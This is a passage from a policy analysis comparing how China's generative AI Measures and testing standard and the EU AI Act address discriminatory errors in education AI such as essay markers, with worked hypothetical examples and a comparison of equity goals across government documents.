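The regulator had published a draft three months earlier. The table compares the final text with a translation of that draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), from DigiChina, a Stanford University project.

| | April 2023 draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | "Measures" | "Effective measures" |
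| Characteristics | Race listed, health not | Health listed, race not |
| Whom Article 4 binds | Those who provide services | Those who provide or use them |
| Generating discriminatory content based on a user's race, nationality or sex | Separate ban | No separate ban |
| Profiling users from what they type | Ban, unless other laws allow it | No separate ban |
| Accuracy and diversity of training data | Provider must be able to ensure it | Provider must take effective measures to improve it |
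| Security assessment | All services open to the public | Only services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Retraining after faulty output | Within three months | No fixed deadline |
| Fine set by the Measures themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

For feedback tools, the most important provision dropped from the draft is probably the separate ban on discriminating by a user's characteristics. The models that Tan and colleagues tested changed their comments when students were Black or Hispanic. If a Chinese tool did the same because a student came from an ethnic minority, the draft would have banned this directly, at least where the student was the user. Under the final text, an official would have to argue that the provider's preventive measures were not effective, without a definition of "effective".

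Other changes made the rules more realistic. No company can ensure that billions of web pages are accurate, but companies can meet a duty to improve the data. A total ban on profiling would also have made it hard to build a tutor that remembers which kinds of equation a student gets wrong. In *平衡与发展*, a note from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) welcomed the final text as more tolerant of an immature technology and better at balancing development with safety. The final text also makes it easier for a provider to comply while leaving a gap between groups in place.

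### Which education systems the rule covers

Article 2 limits the Measures to services that use generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or similar content to the public in mainland China. Wisconsin's dropout alerts, Proctorio's face detection and the Dutch grant checks would all fall outside the Measures because none of them generates content. An AI-writing detector that returns only a score probably would too. The Measures cover education AI such as chatbot tutors and essay markers that write comments, if it is open to the public.

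Article 2 expressly excludes educational institutions, companies and others that develop or apply generative AI without offering it to the public. A university that builds an essay marker for its own staff therefore has no duty under Article 4(2), even if the marker scores all its students. As 段 and colleagues explain, the exclusion spares developers much of the compliance burden at the research stage and reassures companies that want to use generative AI internally. The exclusion makes sense for an office that summarises its own meetings, but less for a university, whose "internal" use can affect thousands of students who had no say in it.

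The Measures do not define "the public", which leaves a common case unclear. A vendor that sells a marking tool only to schools, with no way for students to sign up themselves, could argue that it serves institutions rather than the public. A regulator could answer that students at several hundred schools are the public by any ordinary meaning of the word.

A school can also build its own tool on a commercial model. Article 22 counts a company as a provider even if it supplies the model through a programming interface, so the company must meet the duty for the model it offers to the public. But suppose a university adds its own marking instructions and 5,000 essays that its lecturers have scored. If the lecturers marked down regional expressions, the tool may do the same, and the company's earlier test of the model would not reveal it.

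Article 4 binds both providers and users of a service offered to the public, so a school that uses a commercial marking tool formally shares some responsibility for preventing discrimination. However, the school has no control over most of the stages listed in Article 4(2), and the penalties in Article 21 apply only to providers.

### How the duty becomes a test

Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability" to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithm with the regulator. That description easily covers a general chatbot, but it applies less clearly to a tool that sends comments on homework to one teacher at a time.

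Technical standards set out what companies need for a satisfactory assessment. TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, published a first version, TC260-003, in February 2024. It names more than 30 safety risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated it. Some, such as algorithmic bias, are familiar internationally, while others are specific to China's tightly censored internet.

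Its successor is the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (国家市场监督管理总局, 2025), issued on 25 April 2025 and effective from 1 November 2025. "GB/T" means that the standard is recommended, not compulsory. But according to its introduction, it supports filing, testing and evaluation, so a company that ignored it would find it hard to show that its service was safe. The drafting organisations included DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and iFlytek, which sells AI products to schools.

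The English translation of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern political content, violence, pornography, false information and other banned material. Nine concern discrimination, one for each of the eight characteristics in Article 4(2) and one for "other types". The remaining 14 cover commercial violations (such as copyright infringement), harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in services with special safety needs.

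To test a model, the company or an outside tester builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of the first 17 risks and at least 20 for each of the others. A question on regional discrimination might ask which province's people make the least honest employees. The model passes if it rejects the premise rather than naming a province. The standard lets testers word the questions themselves but requires them to set criteria for judging the answers and to update the bank at least once a month.

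| What the tester checks | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, with software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Answers, with software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
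| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The company must also sample every source of training data before and after collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a term that includes the nine kinds of discrimination.

The requirement in the last row of the table prevents a company from avoiding discriminatory answers by making its model refuse every question about ethnic groups or women. The standard requires a second question bank, made up of harmless questions, with at least 20 on each of several subjects, including ethnicity, geography, gender, age, occupation and health. If a model used in a school refused to help with an essay about a minority festival, that would be unequal service, and this check could detect it.

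### How much discrimination a passing model can show

The 90% pass mark applies to all 31 risks together, so a model can pass even if it gives many discriminatory answers. Suppose the bank has 2,000 questions, 450 of them on discrimination (the minimum of 50 for each of nine kinds). A random sample of 1,000 will then contain about 225 questions on discrimination, including about 25 on region. The model may fail 100 of the 1,000, so if all its other answers are clean, it can give discriminatory answers to 100 of the 225 questions, or 44%, and still pass. If it gives discriminatory answers to all 25 questions on region and fails no others, it scores 97.5%.

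Few companies would release such a model, and the refusal test gives some protection against the crudest failures. But the calculation shows that a pass does not guarantee good performance on any particular kind of discrimination. A separate pass mark for each of the nine kinds would solve this, but the tester would need more questions, since with only 25 per kind, each answer changes the result by four percentage points.

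A company must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords for spotting risky content. The minimum is 200 keywords for each political or other banned-content risk, but only 100 for each kind of discrimination. The minimum number of test questions is the same for both types of risk.

### An essay marker that passes and still marks rural students lower

Suppose a company trains an essay marker on 20,000 essays from schools in two large cities. Its teachers gave high scores to essays with literary vocabulary and examples from museums, concerts and travel. A county then buys the marker for 1,000 students, 600 in town schools and 400 in village schools. As a check, experienced teachers mark all 1,000 essays without knowing who wrote them, and they put half the essays from each group in the top band. The marker's results look like this:

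| | Town students | Village students |
|---|---|---|
| Essays that belong in the top band | 300 | 200 |
| Of these, marked below the top band | 30 | 50 |
| Share wrongly marked down | 10% | 25% |

A village student who deserves a top mark is two and a half times as likely to get a lower one, and with this many essays the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The comments on the 50 village essays politely and sensibly recommend richer vocabulary and more vivid examples, and none mentions where the student lives.

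The company's marker would do well at every stage of the standard's test. The 20,000 training essays contain nothing illegal or insulting, so they easily meet the 96% and 98% thresholds. The standard requires several sources of training data for each language, and schools in two cities could count as several sources. When the tester asks 1,000 questions, the model refuses to rank provinces by honesty or insult farmers, and scores 97%. Raising that score to 100% would not change any village student's mark, because no individual answer contains anything discriminatory. The content test does not measure the pattern of marks, where the discrimination occurs.

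Two other parts of the standard come closer to addressing discrimination. One requires companies to check samples of labelled training data for accuracy, but if the labelling rules favour travel stories, a teacher who gives those stories higher scores has labelled them accurately. The other requires technical measures to make answers more accurate, but the tester only checks that the company's technical plans include such measures. The standard sets no minimum accuracy, either overall or for each group.

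The standard also requires extra protection for important uses, such as medical information, psychological counselling and financial information. Education is not among its examples, though an automated marker that decides who enters a selective class can affect a student's life as much as a lot of financial advice does. The specific requirements for services used by minors concern addiction, payments and wholesome content.

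The county could separately argue that the company has broken Article 4(2), either because the marker discriminates by region or because rural origin comes under "and so on". The company would reply that it took effective measures and cite its 97% as evidence. To rebut this, the county would need the comparison in the table above, which the content test does not require anyone to make.

The mismatch is even greater for systems that predict dropout, because a test of discriminatory content has no text to examine.

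### Rules that could reach unequal errors

Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, may be a better basis for the village students' complaint. It requires organisations that use personal information for automated decisions to ensure that the results are fair and impartial. It applies to dropout predictions as well as generated text, and to a university's own tools as well as commercial ones. Because it refers to results, a school could not defend itself just by showing that the marker's comments were inoffensive. But the law defines "fair" no more precisely than the Measures define "effective", and its explicit ban on unreasonable differential treatment concerns prices and other terms of a transaction.

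If an automated decision has a major effect on someone's interests, Article 24 also lets that person demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by automated means alone. A score that determined admission to a school would probably qualify, but a homework mark seldom would. A school could easily avoid the right to refuse by giving a teacher a real part in the decision, which would then no longer be made by automated means alone. An explanation would cover only one decision, like a rejection letter in Colorado, so it would not show how the marker treats village students as a group.

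China's provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, apply to apps that choose what each user sees, such as a learning app that selects exercises. Users must be able to switch off personalised recommendations or choose an option that ignores their personal characteristics. These choices would help only a student who notices that the app keeps giving her easy exercises. The provisions also created the algorithm filing procedure that the 2023 Measures use.

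The newest rules cover ethics reviews of AI research and development. Ten government departments issued them on a trial basis in April 2026, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). Reviewers must focus on fairness and justice, human well-being, and whether a system is controllable and trustworthy, and must consider the criteria for selecting training data. A reviewer who asked where the 20,000 essays came from could discover the problem with the marker before any student used it.

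These reviews may also cover work that Article 2 of the Measures excludes. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* applied to universities as well as companies and required them to set up an ethics committee or use an outside one. CADE's *China introduces trial ethics rules for AI research and development* describes the final rules as covering research and development that may put human rights, public safety, health or the environment at risk. A university that develops its own dropout model could fit that description, although it might argue that a list of students for advisers to call poses no such risk.

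In *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI*, Yao (2026) reports that Wei Yiming, an industry and technology expert, called the new rules an important refinement of China's science ethics system. Officials are still working out how the ethics reviews should work. In May 2026 the government started a pilot programme in provincial-level regions that host national AI pilot zones. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists algorithmic discrimination among the growing risks that prompted the programme.

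### The Education Ministry's rules for schools

Schools are quickly adopting AI tools that mark essays. *人民直击｜AI批改作文，什么评分标准？* (2026), a July report by 人民网, the People's Daily website, describes tools that score an essay within seconds and correct it sentence by sentence. Makers of education apps and learning tablets advertise marking that rivals a famous teacher's.

The Chinese Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025), written by one of the ministry's expert committees, allows AI to help with grading homework. But it calls for stronger human review and an end to "the direct use of AI outputs as assessment conclusions". It also advises against primary-school students using open-ended content generation on their own.

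*教育部发布AI教育新规* (玩机测评局, 2026) reports that a separate guideline bars teachers from using automatic marks for essays, artwork and open-ended homework directly as a student's final assessment. The article is labelled as AI-written, so the official wording may differ.

Human review would correct some of the village students' marks. A teacher who knows that an essay about the wheat harvest is excellent can overrule an AI marker that gave it a low mark. But teachers tend to pass on AI feedback with few changes, and even careful review can leave the same imbalance. If teachers caught half of the mistakes in each group, 5% of the town students and 12.5% of the village students who deserved a top mark would still miss out, the same ratio as before.

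The guide warns that biased training data could marginalise the views of minority groups. It also says that schools using software to analyse students' behaviour and learning data and warn of psychological crises should avoid "algorithmic bias that misjudges underprivileged communities". Misjudging a group means being wrong about it too often, so this second warning is closer to a concern with unequal errors than anything in the technical standard's content test. To follow this advice, a school would have to compare the software's missed crises and false alarms between groups.

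The guide recommends AI-generated lesson materials for schools in remote areas and "digital teachers" for regions with too few human teachers. This could improve access, but it would also make rural students more dependent on the software. If developers train these tools mostly on the work of city students, the tools will be worse at interpreting the work of the rural students who rely on them most.

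Two documents from 2026 push schools further towards AI. 光明日报's *人工智能时代教师的转型与坚守* (2026) reports that five departments have issued an "AI + education" action plan, and describes a shift from uniform teaching to personalised support. In November the education ministry issued a framework for AI literacy, reproduced in 中国教育新闻网's *教育部印发《中小学生人工智能素养框架（2026年版）》* (2026). The framework sets 12 indicators of what students should know and be able to do, and instructs local authorities to monitor AI literacy regularly and prevent the misuse of AI. The monitoring covers students' abilities, not the tools' errors, but an authority that already collects students' results by school could use the same system to compare an AI marker's scores with teachers' scores in town and village schools.

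### Complaints, inspections and penalties

A student who suspects that the marker is unfair has a limited right to complain under the 2023 Measures. Article 18 gives users the right to complain to the authorities, and Article 22 defines users as those who use the service to generate content. If the teacher uploads the essays, the user is the teacher or the school. The student can still complain to the company, because Article 15 requires providers to accept complaints from the public, publish a time limit for responding and report the outcome.

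The authorities have much stronger powers. Under Article 19 they can inspect a service and require the provider to explain the sources, size and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works. The provider must also supply technical and data support. Robin Pocornie had no such power over Proctorio, and American students would usually have to sue to get this information. A Chinese official could ask for it after a single complaint, or without one. But students depend on the official to ask for the right information. An official who asks only for the labelling rules will not receive a comparison of errors.

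If a provider breaks the Measures, Article 21 refers first to the penalties in other laws. The Personal Information Protection Law, for example, allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover for serious violations. Where no other law sets a penalty, officials can warn or publicly criticise the provider and order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

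Outside education, China's internet regulator and three other departments ran a campaign from November 2024 to February 2025 in which they told platforms to stop charging customers different prices for the same goods based on characteristics such as age, occupation or spending power. This kind of discrimination is much easier to prove than discrimination in essay marking, because customers can compare prices for the same product, while students' marks are for different essays.

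### The case for testing before launch

The main argument for China's approach is that it checks systems before launch, which can prevent harm and does not depend on a student finding out that a system exists. DUO's risk score, by contrast, ran for about a decade before anyone counted whom it affected. Latham & Watkins' *中国人工智能监管新规* (2023) described China as ahead of other jurisdictions in regulating AI. China's standard also gives companies specific test scores to meet, which Colorado's 2024 act did not.

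The drawback of definite numbers is that companies will work towards whatever the regulator measures. A company that scores 88% a month before launch will spend that month improving its answers to the test questions, and has less reason to check whether its automated marker treats village students fairly. Since companies can write their own question banks, they may also become too familiar with the questions.

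In its introduction to the translated standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation, CSET doubts how far regulators can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. The standard requires companies to have a procedure for repeating their safety assessment after an important update, but a small change to the marking instructions could alter the gap between town and village students without counting as important.

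China could add a test for unequal errors without rewriting Article 4(2). Article 16 directs government departments, including those responsible for education, to develop rules or guidelines for generative AI in their fields. The ministry's 2025 guide also recommends that education authorities keep a "whitelist" of tools that schools may use. An authority could refuse to list an essay marker until the company had compared the tool's marks with those of teachers who did not know the writers, separately for town and village schools. For this comparison, the county in the example would need 1,000 essays and a few teachers for about a week.

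## The European Union's high-risk rules for education AI

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to examine the data behind a system for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, whereas China's content test checks for offensive answers. The Act covers software that scores or predicts as well as software that writes. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its main duties for education AI were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days before that date postponed them to 2 December 2027.

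### Which education systems are high-risk

The Act regulates AI mainly by its purpose. It bans a few practices outright, sets strict duties for "high-risk" systems, requires some others, such as chatbots, to disclose that they are AI, and leaves most of the rest alone. Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components of products such as lifts. Others are high-risk because the provider intends them for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas. Its education entry lists four uses:

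1. deciding who gets into an institution or programme, or assigning people to one
2. evaluating what students have learned
3. assessing the level of education a person will receive or can access
4. monitoring students and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests

The table gives examples from the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which the European Commission, the EU's executive, published for consultation in May. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

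| Use | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Admission and assignment | Evaluating applications, assigning pupils to schools, deciding who qualifies for a scholarship | A university chatbot that explains entry requirements |
| Learning outcomes | Marking quizzes, tests and exams that count towards a final grade | Tutoring and feedback that do not affect grades |
| Level of education | Placing students in beginner or advanced classes, or in special education | Course suggestions for a student's own use |
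| Monitoring tests | Watching students during exams, online or in person | Checking homework for plagiarism |

Many of the systems in which researchers have found bias are therefore outside the strict rules. A model that gives Black students more praise and less criticism is not high-risk if its comments never influence a grade, but it becomes high-risk if a teacher uses its reports to decide end-of-term grades. The draft also excludes software that tracks students' progress and informs teachers, so a dropout alert that leads only to a call from an adviser is probably not high-risk. A fixed points system like the Dutch student-finance agency's might not count as AI, because the Act's definition, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs.

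The exclusion of homework checks is harder to defend. The Commission excludes them because students do homework unsupervised and the software does not watch them live. Both reasons apply equally to AI-writing detectors, which the draft does not mention in this context. A detector whose result can help get a student expelled would then face fewer duties than software that marks a quiz worth 5% of a grade. The Commission reviewed Annex III in May 2026 and concluded it needed no immediate changes, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

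Classification depends on the purpose the provider states, and the maker of a general chatbot does not sell it for marking exams. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. A school that used a chatbot to mark final exams could therefore become responsible for documenting a model it knows almost nothing about. The chatbot's maker normally has to help, but not if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

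### Narrow tasks and profiling

A provider can exempt a system from the high-risk category, even if its use is on the list, when the system does only one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by the year of study applied for
- improves finished human work, such as correcting unclear wording in an exam paper
- detects unusual patterns in past human decisions, such as a teacher suddenly marking more harshly
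- prepares for an assessment without making it, such as translating an applicant's documents

None of these exceptions applies if the system profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance, reliability or behaviour. The Commission counts assigning children to schools based on their addresses and family circumstances as profiling, so a program that does this remains high-risk. A system is not exempt just because a person makes the final decision.

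Software that marks exams is unlikely to qualify for an exception. The Commission does not accept scoring as a narrow procedural task. Marking probably also counts as profiling, since the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a candidate's exam answers are personal data.

Two of the draft's examples are less convincing. In one, a human supervisor suspects a student of cheating during an online test, and an AI system analyses the student's typing and mouse movements and reports that they are consistent with cheating. The Commission exempts this as an improvement to finished human work, although the system is evaluating the student's behaviour.

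The other is software that uses facial recognition to confirm a candidate's identity. The draft exempts it because a person decides what to do if the match fails. Students with darker skin could still lose exam time if the software failed more often for them, which was Robin Pocornie's complaint about Proctorio. The exemption would not cover an identity check built into a wider monitoring package, because the Commission would assess the package as a whole.

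Providers decide for themselves whether an exception applies, but they must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the Commission tried to drop the registration requirement, but the legislature kept it. Registration at least lets an authority find the systems whose providers claimed an exception and ask those providers for their reasons.

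### The ban on inferring emotions

Since 2 February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers both selling such systems for use in schools and using them there. Exam software may be used to detect signs that a student is copying, but not to infer from her face whether she is anxious or bored.

The ban on emotion recognition is the Act's simplest protection against discrimination in education, because it applies without anyone having to show that the software misreads some groups' faces more often than others'. Systems that fall under the medical or safety exception can still be high-risk, since Annex III lists emotion recognition separately.

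### One exam marker, duty by duty

A company is developing software that marks final-year history essays, which it plans to sell to public schools after the duties start. It trains the software on old exam scripts and the marks examiners gave them, then tests it on essays that experienced examiners have marked separately. In the test, 8,000 essays deserve a pass, 7,200 by students from the ethnic majority and 800 by students from minorities. The software wrongly fails 216 of the majority students' essays (3%) and 96 of the minority students' essays (12%).

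The company's first duty is risk management under Article 9, which requires it to identify and reduce risks to fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. Before selling the marker, the company must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose, according to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal. The company chooses the numerical threshold itself. If it allows the rate of wrongful fails to differ by at most two percentage points between ethnic groups, the marker fails by a wide margin. If it allows the marker to wrongly fail at most 5% of all deserving students, the marker passes with 3.9%. An authority could argue that the second threshold does not suit the marker's purpose, but the Act contains no figure to support that argument.

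Article 10, on data, contains the most important duty for preventing discrimination. Training and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible, and must have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom schools will use the system. The company must examine the data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. It must also consider its assumptions about what the data measure. Here it would have to ask whether examiners reward a polished style as well as an understanding of history, which could disadvantage second-language writers.

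A company that never looked for bias could not meet this duty. However, the Act does not specify how many minority students' scripts are sufficient. If minority students write 10% of exam essays, a training set in which they wrote 10% of the scripts represents the population accurately, yet the marker may still learn mostly from the majority. Article 10 also concerns the data rather than the marks, so a company with balanced data could satisfy much of it even if a gap in marks remained. The company would still find it hard to show that its measures worked unless it compared the groups' marks.

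Next, the company must produce technical documentation that shows how the marker meets the requirements. Annex IV, which lists what the documentation must contain, comes closest to requiring the comparison in the example. The company must include the system's accuracy for the specific groups on whom schools will use it, and the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts. The 3% and 12% figures therefore belong in the documentation. But the Act does not specify which groups to compare or how large a gap is acceptable, and the documentation is meant for the authorities rather than students.

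Article 14, on human oversight, requires the company to design the marker so that teachers can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and overrule it. The company does not have to show that oversight narrows the gap between groups. A teacher who reads the failed essays can overturn the failing marks of some of the 96 minority students, but human review can also widen a gap, as it did in the Dutch grant checks.

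Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the company must declare in the instructions for use. appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act does not clearly define accuracy. The company could truthfully declare that the marker fails fewer than 4% of students who deserve to pass. The instructions must also cover performance for specific groups, but only "when appropriate", and a company with an embarrassing result has a reason to read those words narrowly. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*, the Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which could eventually give "appropriate" a more definite meaning.

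The company then declares that its own product complies. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can need an outside assessment. The company also registers the marker in a public EU database, a provider duty listed in WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). Registration does not require error rates for different groups, but it would let students find out that the marker exists.

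Before it uses the marker, the school must itself assess the effects on fundamental rights. Article 27 places this duty on public bodies and private providers of public services, and Recital 96 names education as an area in which private bodies may provide such services. The school must describe how it will use the marker, which students the marker could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what the school will do if harm occurs. It must send the results to the national authority, and a public authority that uses the marker must also put a summary in the EU database.

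In its assessment, the school could list lower marks for minority students as a risk and describe its appeals procedure without testing the AI marker on any essays. To make the assessment useful, it would have to ask the company for results by student group or test a sample itself. The EU's AI Office must provide a questionnaire for these assessments, and a question about error rates by group would help more than another about possible harms.

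None of these duties sets a maximum gap between groups. There are good reasons not to set one limit for everything from admissions to exam monitoring, since measures of fairness conflict and errors have different consequences. The Act also does not require the company to publish its error rates by group, although such a rule would avoid this problem.

### Checking for racial bias without data on race

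To calculate the 3% and the 12%, the company must know which students belong to ethnic minorities. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, forbids processing data on race or ethnic origin, religion, health and certain other sensitive matters unless an exception applies. Sex, age and first language are not on that list, so the company can compare boys with girls under the ordinary privacy rules, but it needs an exception to compare white students with black students.

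The original AI Act contained an exception that let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment, moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to providers and deployers of any AI system. It covers bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. A school can therefore use sensitive data to check for bias in an AI marking tool it has bought, and the provider of a homework detector can check its product even though the detector is not high-risk.

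An organisation may use sensitive data to correct bias only if doing so is strictly necessary and no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job effectively. It must replace names with codes or use similar protections, restrict who sees the data, and not pass it to anyone else. It must also record why it needed the data, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

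The exam company could probably show that synthetic data were not enough. Synthetic essays can show that the marker penalises certain phrases, but not how many real minority students write that way. Anonymous data might sometimes be enough, as in the Dutch grant checks, where group totals revealed the disparity. An organisation that can get such totals will struggle to justify using individual records.

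The ban on passing data to others could make checks harder. If the school knows students' ethnic origins and the company has the model, the school cannot simply send the company its list. But the school can make the comparison itself, because it has the marks. It is less clear whether it may give the data to an independent auditor working on its behalf. Having to delete the data is also awkward, because the company may need it to repeat the test after an update, though it can keep the error rates.

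The main privacy objection is that a file linking students to their ethnic origin or disability is dangerous whatever its purpose, because someone could steal it or a later government could demand it. Students can hardly refuse a request from the school that marks their exams, and many are children. Extending the exception to every AI provider adds to the risk, because each company initially judges for itself whether its check is strictly necessary. These are good reasons to test a small sample of volunteers rather than build a register of all students, but weaker reasons to forbid the check, because without it no one can measure the harm to minority students whom the AI wrongly fails.

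Article 4a permits these checks but does not require them. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias, but it does not yet apply. The amendment states that the permission creates no obligation for anyone else. Until December 2027, the AI Act does not require anyone to test an exam-marking system for racial bias, although both the company and the school may do so.

### Why the duties moved to December 2027

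The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, said the main reasons were that the technical standards explaining how companies can comply were late, as were the national authorities and procedures for checking compliance. Lawmakers concluded that keeping the original date would make compliance much more expensive.

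The standards matter because the Act's wording is general. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply, so a standard on data could in practice decide what "sufficiently representative" means. A joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for the standards. One of its convenors gave a talk on Article 10 in June 2025 (Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*), but a year later lawmakers still cited late standards as a reason for the delay. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also calls late standards a major implementation challenge. The amendment urges the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time, but the December 2027 date applies whether or not they are ready.

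Many governments also missed the 2 August 2025 deadline to designate supervisory authorities. When the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the timetable after the amendment, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had fully notified the Commission of a national contact point, and three other countries still had to adopt their decisions. If the rules had applied from the original date, students in much of the EU would have had rights that no authority was ready to enforce.

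However, the delay also rewards the institutions that caused it. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* notes that the guidance that companies had asked for appeared in the same week as the decision to move the deadlines. Lawmakers maintained that the changes would not reduce protection, which is hard to accept for students who sit exams in the meantime. A company could have started comparing its AI marker's errors across groups of students without waiting for a standard.

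A system on the market before 2 December 2027 has to meet the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. If a company first sells an exam-marking system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to new customers without meeting those duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but public schools could use the exam-marking system for three summers of exams before then. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid major improvements, including ones that would reduce bias. The advantage may not last long for products built on language models, because replacing the underlying model would often be a significant change.

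### What protects students until then

The ban on inferring emotions already applies. Schools must also help staff learn about AI, but since the July amendment they no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about it. The Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them, but this right has little effect while the rules defining high-risk systems are on hold.

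Students therefore depend mainly on older laws. EU law forbids direct and indirect racial discrimination in education and eases the burden of proof for students, but Robin Pocornie's claim about Proctorio still failed. EU law protects less completely against discrimination in schools based on disability, religion or sex, so students who face it rely more on national law.

The GDPR gives students access to their personal data and, with exceptions, a right not to face a significant decision made by software alone. As in China, that second right doesn't apply if a teacher is genuinely involved in the decision. Schools must also assess high-risk uses of personal data in advance. Data protection authorities can investigate without waiting for a student to prove anything, as the Dutch authority did with the grant checks.

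These laws mostly help after harm has occurred, and none requires the company to test its marker for bias before selling it. A school that buys a marker now can require this testing in the contract. It could ask for the group-by-group accuracy figures that Annex IV will require, measured on students like its own, and for the right to cancel if the company can't provide them.

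## What stated equity goals commit anyone to measure

A school that buys exam-marking software can require bias testing in the contract. Government policies on AI in education tend to be vaguer. Many contain an equity goal, meaning a statement that education AI should be fair or inclusive, or should narrow the gaps between students. Such a goal is unlikely to change much unless somebody has to check whether schools are meeting it.

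### Seven tests for an equity goal

A goal that outsiders can check has seven parts:

1. a named group of students
2. a metric, such as the false positive rate
3. a baseline, meaning the value of the metric today
4. a target or threshold
5. the data needed to calculate the metric
6. a body responsible for calculating it
7. a consequence for missing the target

The hypothetical Chinese county whose essay-marking software underrated village students could write such a goal in a few sentences. The group is village students, and the metric is the share of their top-band essays that the software puts in a lower band. The baseline is 25%, compared with 10% for town students, and the target is to cut that gap from 15 points to three within a year. Teachers supply the data by marking 1,000 essays without knowing who wrote them. The county's education bureau publishes the result, and the company loses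 its contract if the gap is still above three points. A promise of "fair AI for rural students" would specify only the group.

### Six documents compared

China's Ministry of Education predicts in its *White Paper on China's Smart Education* (2025) that AI will "effectively narrow disparities in education across regions" and between urban and rural areas. The ministry and four other departments issued the latest national plan, the *"AI + Education" Action Plan*, in April 2026. It promotes AI in rural schools and in the central and western regions, with the goal of "high-quality and balanced education".

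President Trump's April 2025 order, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth*, aims to ensure that "every American has the opportunity to learn about AI". In its product safety standards for England, *Generative AI*, last updated in January 2026, the Department for Education expects suppliers to test products with "a diverse and realistic range of potential users". The 2023 guidance on generative AI from UNESCO, the United Nations' education agency, assesses risks to values such as "inclusion, equity, gender equality", according to *Guidance for generative AI in education and research*, a summary by the EU training agency Cedefop.

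The sixth document, Colorado's repealed 2024 act, was a general AI law, but it covered university admissions and makes a useful comparison. In the table, "access only" means the document counts the people reached or sets targets for reaching them, but does not measure or set targets for how well the software works for them.

| Document | Group | Metric | Baseline | Target | Data | Responsible body | Consequence |
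|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, white paper | Yes | Access only | No | No | Access only | Yes | No |
| China, action plan | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| US order | No | Access only | No | Access only, to be set later | Access only | Yes | No |
| England, product standards | Partly | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| UNESCO, guidance | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | No |
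| Colorado, 2024 act | Yes | Institution's choice | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the six sets a baseline or a limit for gaps between groups. Five assign responsibility to someone, but only Colorado's act carried a penalty, and it never took effect.

Some policy documents cannot reasonably be expected to pass all seven tests. A white paper announces priorities, UNESCO cannot fine schools, and a ministry can fill in the details later. For example, China's action plan calls for security assessment standards for education AI, which could require companies to compare errors between town and village students. But the plan's stated aim in reviewing education models is to ensure that their content is "positive, healthy, and oriented toward social good", which is closer to China's existing test for offensive answers than to such a comparison.

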